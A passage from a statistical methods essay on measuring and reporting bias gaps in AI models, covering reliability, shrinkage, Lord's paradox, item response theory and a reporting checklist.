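| 400 items, one wording | 400 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
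| 100 items, all in nine wordings | 900 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| 400 items, all in nine wordings | 3,600 | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| 900 items, each in one of nine wordings | 900 | 1.2 | 0.72 |

The model-by-item component is by far the largest, but the design with 100 items already divides it by 100. The wording component stays at 9 until the researcher adds a second wording. Even an unlimited number of items in one wording would give a reliability of only 4/13, or 0.31. The last design gives the best result with a quarter of the answers that the fourth design needs, but it requires 900 good items.

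These standard errors include only relative error, which affects the order of the models. The choice of wording may also shift every model's gap by the same amount. If these shifts have a variance of 9, the standard error for the size of one gap in the first design rises from 3.7 to 4.8.

The reliability also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that a source of variance can be treated as random, so that the conclusion covers other examples of it, or as fixed. A company that will only ever use one wording needs to know only how models react to that wording, so it can treat wording as fixed. The variance of 9 then counts as true variance, and the reliability with the same 100 items rises from 0.22 to 13/18, or 0.72, but the conclusion no longer applies to other wordings.

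When the groups have different questions, a gap can't be calculated for each item. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues instead analyse the two scores together and calculate each component of the difference from their variances and covariance. Their method allows errors in the two scores to be correlated. They also cite the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which call for a reliability estimate whenever people interpret and act on a difference between scores.

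Real variance components vary a lot between tests, so researchers need a pilot to estimate them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark scored by AI judges and a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. On the safety benchmark, judges and their interactions accounted for about 73% of the error variance, and the average effect of wording for less than 0.5%. On the multiple-choice benchmark, the questions accounted for about 80%. Using three judges and three wordings on the safety benchmark would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much would reduce it by only another 5%. Messing studied the precision of a benchmark's average score, so the best design for ranking models could differ.

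In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) made models the object of measurement and used 350,000 judgments to study benchmarks scored by AI judges. A judge's preference for particular models limits reliability in the same way as the wording component. With a single judge from a pool of nine, the reliability of MT-Bench scores could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were used. When Anand kept only the six current judges in the pool, the limit rose to just under 0.80. Having judges compare two answers directly raised it to 0.986, but answers shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so each pair had to appear in both orders.

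Developers can also raise reliability by choosing items on which models differ. Differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the score variance on a set that Anand selected this way, compared with less than 5% on two of three public benchmarks. A bias test built like this should rank models better, but it doesn't estimate the average gap on ordinary material, because it leaves out items on which all models behave alike.

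The main drawback of generalizability theory is that estimates from a small pilot are very uncertain. In the simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, four wordings gave an estimated wording variance of 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Even with Anand's 42 systems, the interval for the true variance between systems was wider than the estimate. The interval for the smallest detectable difference extended only about 7% either side of the estimate, because calculating it doesn't require the true variance. The standard error is therefore more trustworthy than the reliability when researchers have few models.

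Repeated runs can also fail without anyone noticing. At first, the service that connected to the judges in Anand's study returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeated requests. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces an observed gap with the gap expected on the next measurement, given regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.44 and an average gap of 3 points, an observed gap of 8 becomes 3 + 0.44 × (8 − 3), or 5.2. A hierarchical model estimates the average gap, the variance of the true gaps and the shrunken gaps together, and it pulls noisier gaps more strongly toward the average.

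Shrinkage makes estimates of individual gaps more accurate on average. It changes their ranking only when their standard errors differ, because otherwise every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the average. It doesn't help researchers test whether the average gap is zero, which they can do directly.

Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, applied shrinkage to estimates of how much schools in North Carolina raised pupils' test scores. It reduced the average squared error by an estimated 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools. However, shrunken estimates understate how much schools really differ. For elementary schools, the raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and the shrunken ones 0.097, while the estimated true value was 0.109. Researchers who want the overall spread between groups should estimate it directly, as Lum and colleagues do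 with their double-corrected estimator.

The improvement on average can come at the expense of unusual cases. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage makes the estimate worse for anything whose true value lies more than

√(2 + error variance / true variance)

true standard deviations from the average. In the example with 100 items and nine wordings, this comes to 1.81 standard deviations, or 3.6 points. A model with a true gap of 8 points is 5 points from the average. Its raw gap has a typical error of 2.3 points, but its shrunken gap has a typical error of about 3.0 and is usually too small. An auditor looking for the most biased model would have reason to object.

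The same problem is more serious for small groups of people. Their scores are noisy, so shrinkage pulls them most of the way to the average and can hide a real disparity. Something similar happened with Hospital Compare, a US government website that published death rates after heart attacks. Its statistical model moved the rates of small hospitals close to the national average, although hospitals that treat few such patients typically have higher death rates. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015), Edward George and colleagues asked whether the apparently average performance of small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption". They examined this with records of 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals, according to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*.

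Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the fault lay in the choice of average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) added the number of patients to the Hospital Compare model, which had assumed that small hospitals were like large ones, and its predictions improved significantly. Hull and Kolesár similarly recommend letting the average depend on the standard error when the two are related. They also point out that raw scores can be unfair in the opposite direction, because an auditor who uses them will flag small groups or institutions too often.

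Without some borrowing, auditors may have to merge small groups or leave them out. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) uses borrowing to keep such groups separate, but reports that some remain too small for useful estimates. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses regression for the same problem. An estimate for older Black women, for example, could draw on results for older people, Black people and women. This assumes that the combination has no large effect of its own, an assumption auditors often want to test.

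Evidence on shrinkage from other fields is mixed. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites pairs of identical drug trials in which shrinkage predicted results for subgroups of patients better than standard estimates did. In simulated school assessments, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy borrowing increased the error for very small groups that differed from the source. A small shrunken gap for a group of 20 people is therefore not evidence that the system treats them like everyone else, so auditors should publish the raw gap and its interval next to the shrunken one.

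### Keeping the two scores separate

A gap of 5 points can come from accuracies of 95% and 90% or from 65% and 60%. In the second case, both groups get poor service, which the gap alone doesn't show. Publishing both scores takes no extra work and lets readers calculate the gap.

Since the 1990s the organisational psychologist Jeffrey Edwards has argued, like Cronbach and Furby, that researchers should keep the two scores separate in their analyses too, because the two may have different effects. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gap between stated values (X) and choices (Y) predicts complaints from users. Using the gap as the predictor amounts to fitting

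complaints = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y, with b₂ forced to equal −b₁

If users complain only about selfish choices, regardless of the model's stated values, the gap would still tend to predict complaints because models that choose selfishly have larger gaps. The researcher might then mistakenly blame hypocrisy. Estimating b₁ and b₂ freely would show that b₁ is close to zero.

For squared gaps, Edwards replaces the single predictor with five:

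complaints = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

A squared difference is the special case in which b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ equals b₅, and b₄ equals −2b₃. Researchers can test whether their data fit these constraints instead of assuming they do.

Edwards's method tests what a gap predicts or what predicts it, so it doesn't directly help with any of the three questions. It also needs many more observations than a study of 20 AI models provides, and noise in X and Y still distorts its coefficients. A joint hierarchical model can account for this noise by estimating each AI model's two true scores and the correlation between them. The researcher can then calculate the gap from those estimates, with a margin of error. But with few AI models, the correlation will be very uncertain, and the result may depend heavily on what the researcher assumed about it.

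### Adjusting for the starting score

When researchers measure bias before and after a treatment, they can adjust the final score for the starting score instead of subtracting one from the other. Frederic Lord showed in 1967 that the two methods can disagree. In his example, a university studies how its food affects students' weight over a year. One statistician subtracts each student's starting weight from their final weight and finds no average change among either men or women. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men ended up heavier on average.

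Debiasing can produce the same puzzle, which became known as Lord's paradox. Suppose company A uses one method on its models and company B uses another. Within each company, a model that starts 1 point above the company's average gap finishes half a point above it, on average:

| | Average gap before | Average gap after | Change | Expected final gap for a model that starts at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
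| Company A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Company B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 |

Subtraction shows no average change with either method. Adjustment shows that company B's models finish 3 points lower than company A's models that started with the same gap.

Both calculations are correct. Subtraction shows whether the two companies' average gaps changed by different amounts, while adjustment shows whether models with the same starting gap finish with different ones. A starting gap of 7 is unusually small for company A's models and unusually large for company B's, so models that start there tend to move back towards their own company's average.

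Which answer reflects the effect of the methods depends on what would have happened without them. If the companies' models differ in lasting ways and would have kept their average gaps, subtraction is right and neither method worked. Measurement error alone could produce the table. If every model's true gap stayed the same and the measurement had a reliability of 0.5 within each company, the adjusted difference would still be 3 points. Adjustment is right if a developer chose each model's method based on its measured starting gap, for example by using one method on all models above 7 points and the other on the rest. The relationship between starting and final gaps must also continue in a straight line across that cutoff.

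Random assignment removes the conflict because the groups' starting gaps differ only by chance. Both methods then estimate the same effect, and adjustment is usually more precise. If starting and final gaps have equal standard deviations and correlate at 0.5, adjustment gives an estimate with 25% less variance than subtraction does. The added precision helps when comparing the average effects of treatments, but not when ranking individual models.

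The same choice arises with fairness gaps between groups of people. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a group's results with those of the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones in both groups. If 20% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's are hard, its accuracy is 86% for A and 78% for B. The raw gap of 8 points falls to zero after matching on difficulty. A developer looking for the cause needs the matched comparison, but the raw gap shows that people in group B receive wrong answers more often.

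### Latent-variable methods

Percentages have another drawback, which is that 5 points near the ceiling may mean more than 5 points in the middle. Item response theory models the log-odds of a correct answer instead. A simple version for bias is

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − item's difficulty − model's penalty for group B

where the last term applies only to items about group B. On this scale, the difference between 95% and 90% is 0.75, while the difference between 55% and 50% is 0.20. The method can therefore rank models differently from the raw gap. It also allows comparisons between models that answered different items, provided some items link the sets. It assumes that one ability explains most of the results, and that the items differ only in difficulty unless the researcher adds more terms.

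Psychologists use related tests to find items that work differently for different groups. They compare people of equal ability and check whether one group gets an item wrong more often. An AI researcher can use the same method to find items that put group B at a disadvantage. But if groups A and B have different questions, these tests need some items that the researcher trusts to be fair. If every question about group B is unfairly hard by the same amount, the model will simply appear less able on group B. Counterfactual swaps avoid this problem because both versions come from the same item.

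Latent change scores apply a similar idea to measurements before and after a treatment:

true score after = true score before + true change

One alternative is to test models with several sets of items on each occasion and use the agreement between the sets to separate true change from noise. The researcher can then estimate the average true change, its variance and its correlation with the starting score. This method assumes that the items measure the same thing on both occasions. That assumption would fail if debiasing taught a model to recognise the benchmark's format, because its scores would improve without any change in how it treats people.

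All these methods were developed for tests taken by hundreds or thousands of people. With 20 models, each item's difficulty is estimated from 20 answers, and if half are correct, the success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Rerunning the same models reduces sampling noise but does not enlarge the sample of models. Dozens of fine-tuned versions of one base model do not solve the problem either, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A simple item response model with strong assumptions about its parameters may still be useful, but estimates of how change varies between models will rarely be useful.

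### When the plain difference is right

The raw difference is the right quantity when a law or a harm is defined by the gap. If a screening tool misses 12% of cancers in one group and 7% in another, the harm is the 5 extra missed cancers per 100. Switching to log-odds or matching patients on difficulty may help explain those missed cancers, but it doesn't reduce their number. If a regulator limits the difference between two groups' error rates, a company has to report that difference, with its standard error.

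The raw difference is also a good choice for a claim about one named model. Shrinkage improves accuracy on average across models but reduces it for some, and the named model may be one of them. Hull and Kolesár likewise recommend unshrunken estimates for judging a particular teacher. For an average gap across many models, the plain mean of the differences is usually enough, provided that a difference of zero means no bias and the standard error accounts for the choice of items and wordings.

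### A reporting checklist

A report of a gap should include:

- the formula for the gap, which score comes first, and what a gap of zero means
- both scores as well as their difference, with the number of people or items behind each
- the object of measurement, and which models, languages or people the conclusion should apply to
- the number of items, templates, wordings, repeated answers, judges and training seeds
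- a standard error or interval for the gap, and which sources of error it covers
- for a swap, the result of a harmless rewording of about the same size, with the signed change as well as the flip rate
- for a ranking, the reliability of the gap in that set of models, with its own interval
- for a debiasing gain, the result for untreated models or a second measurement before treatment
- the raw gap next to any shrunken, adjusted or matched version
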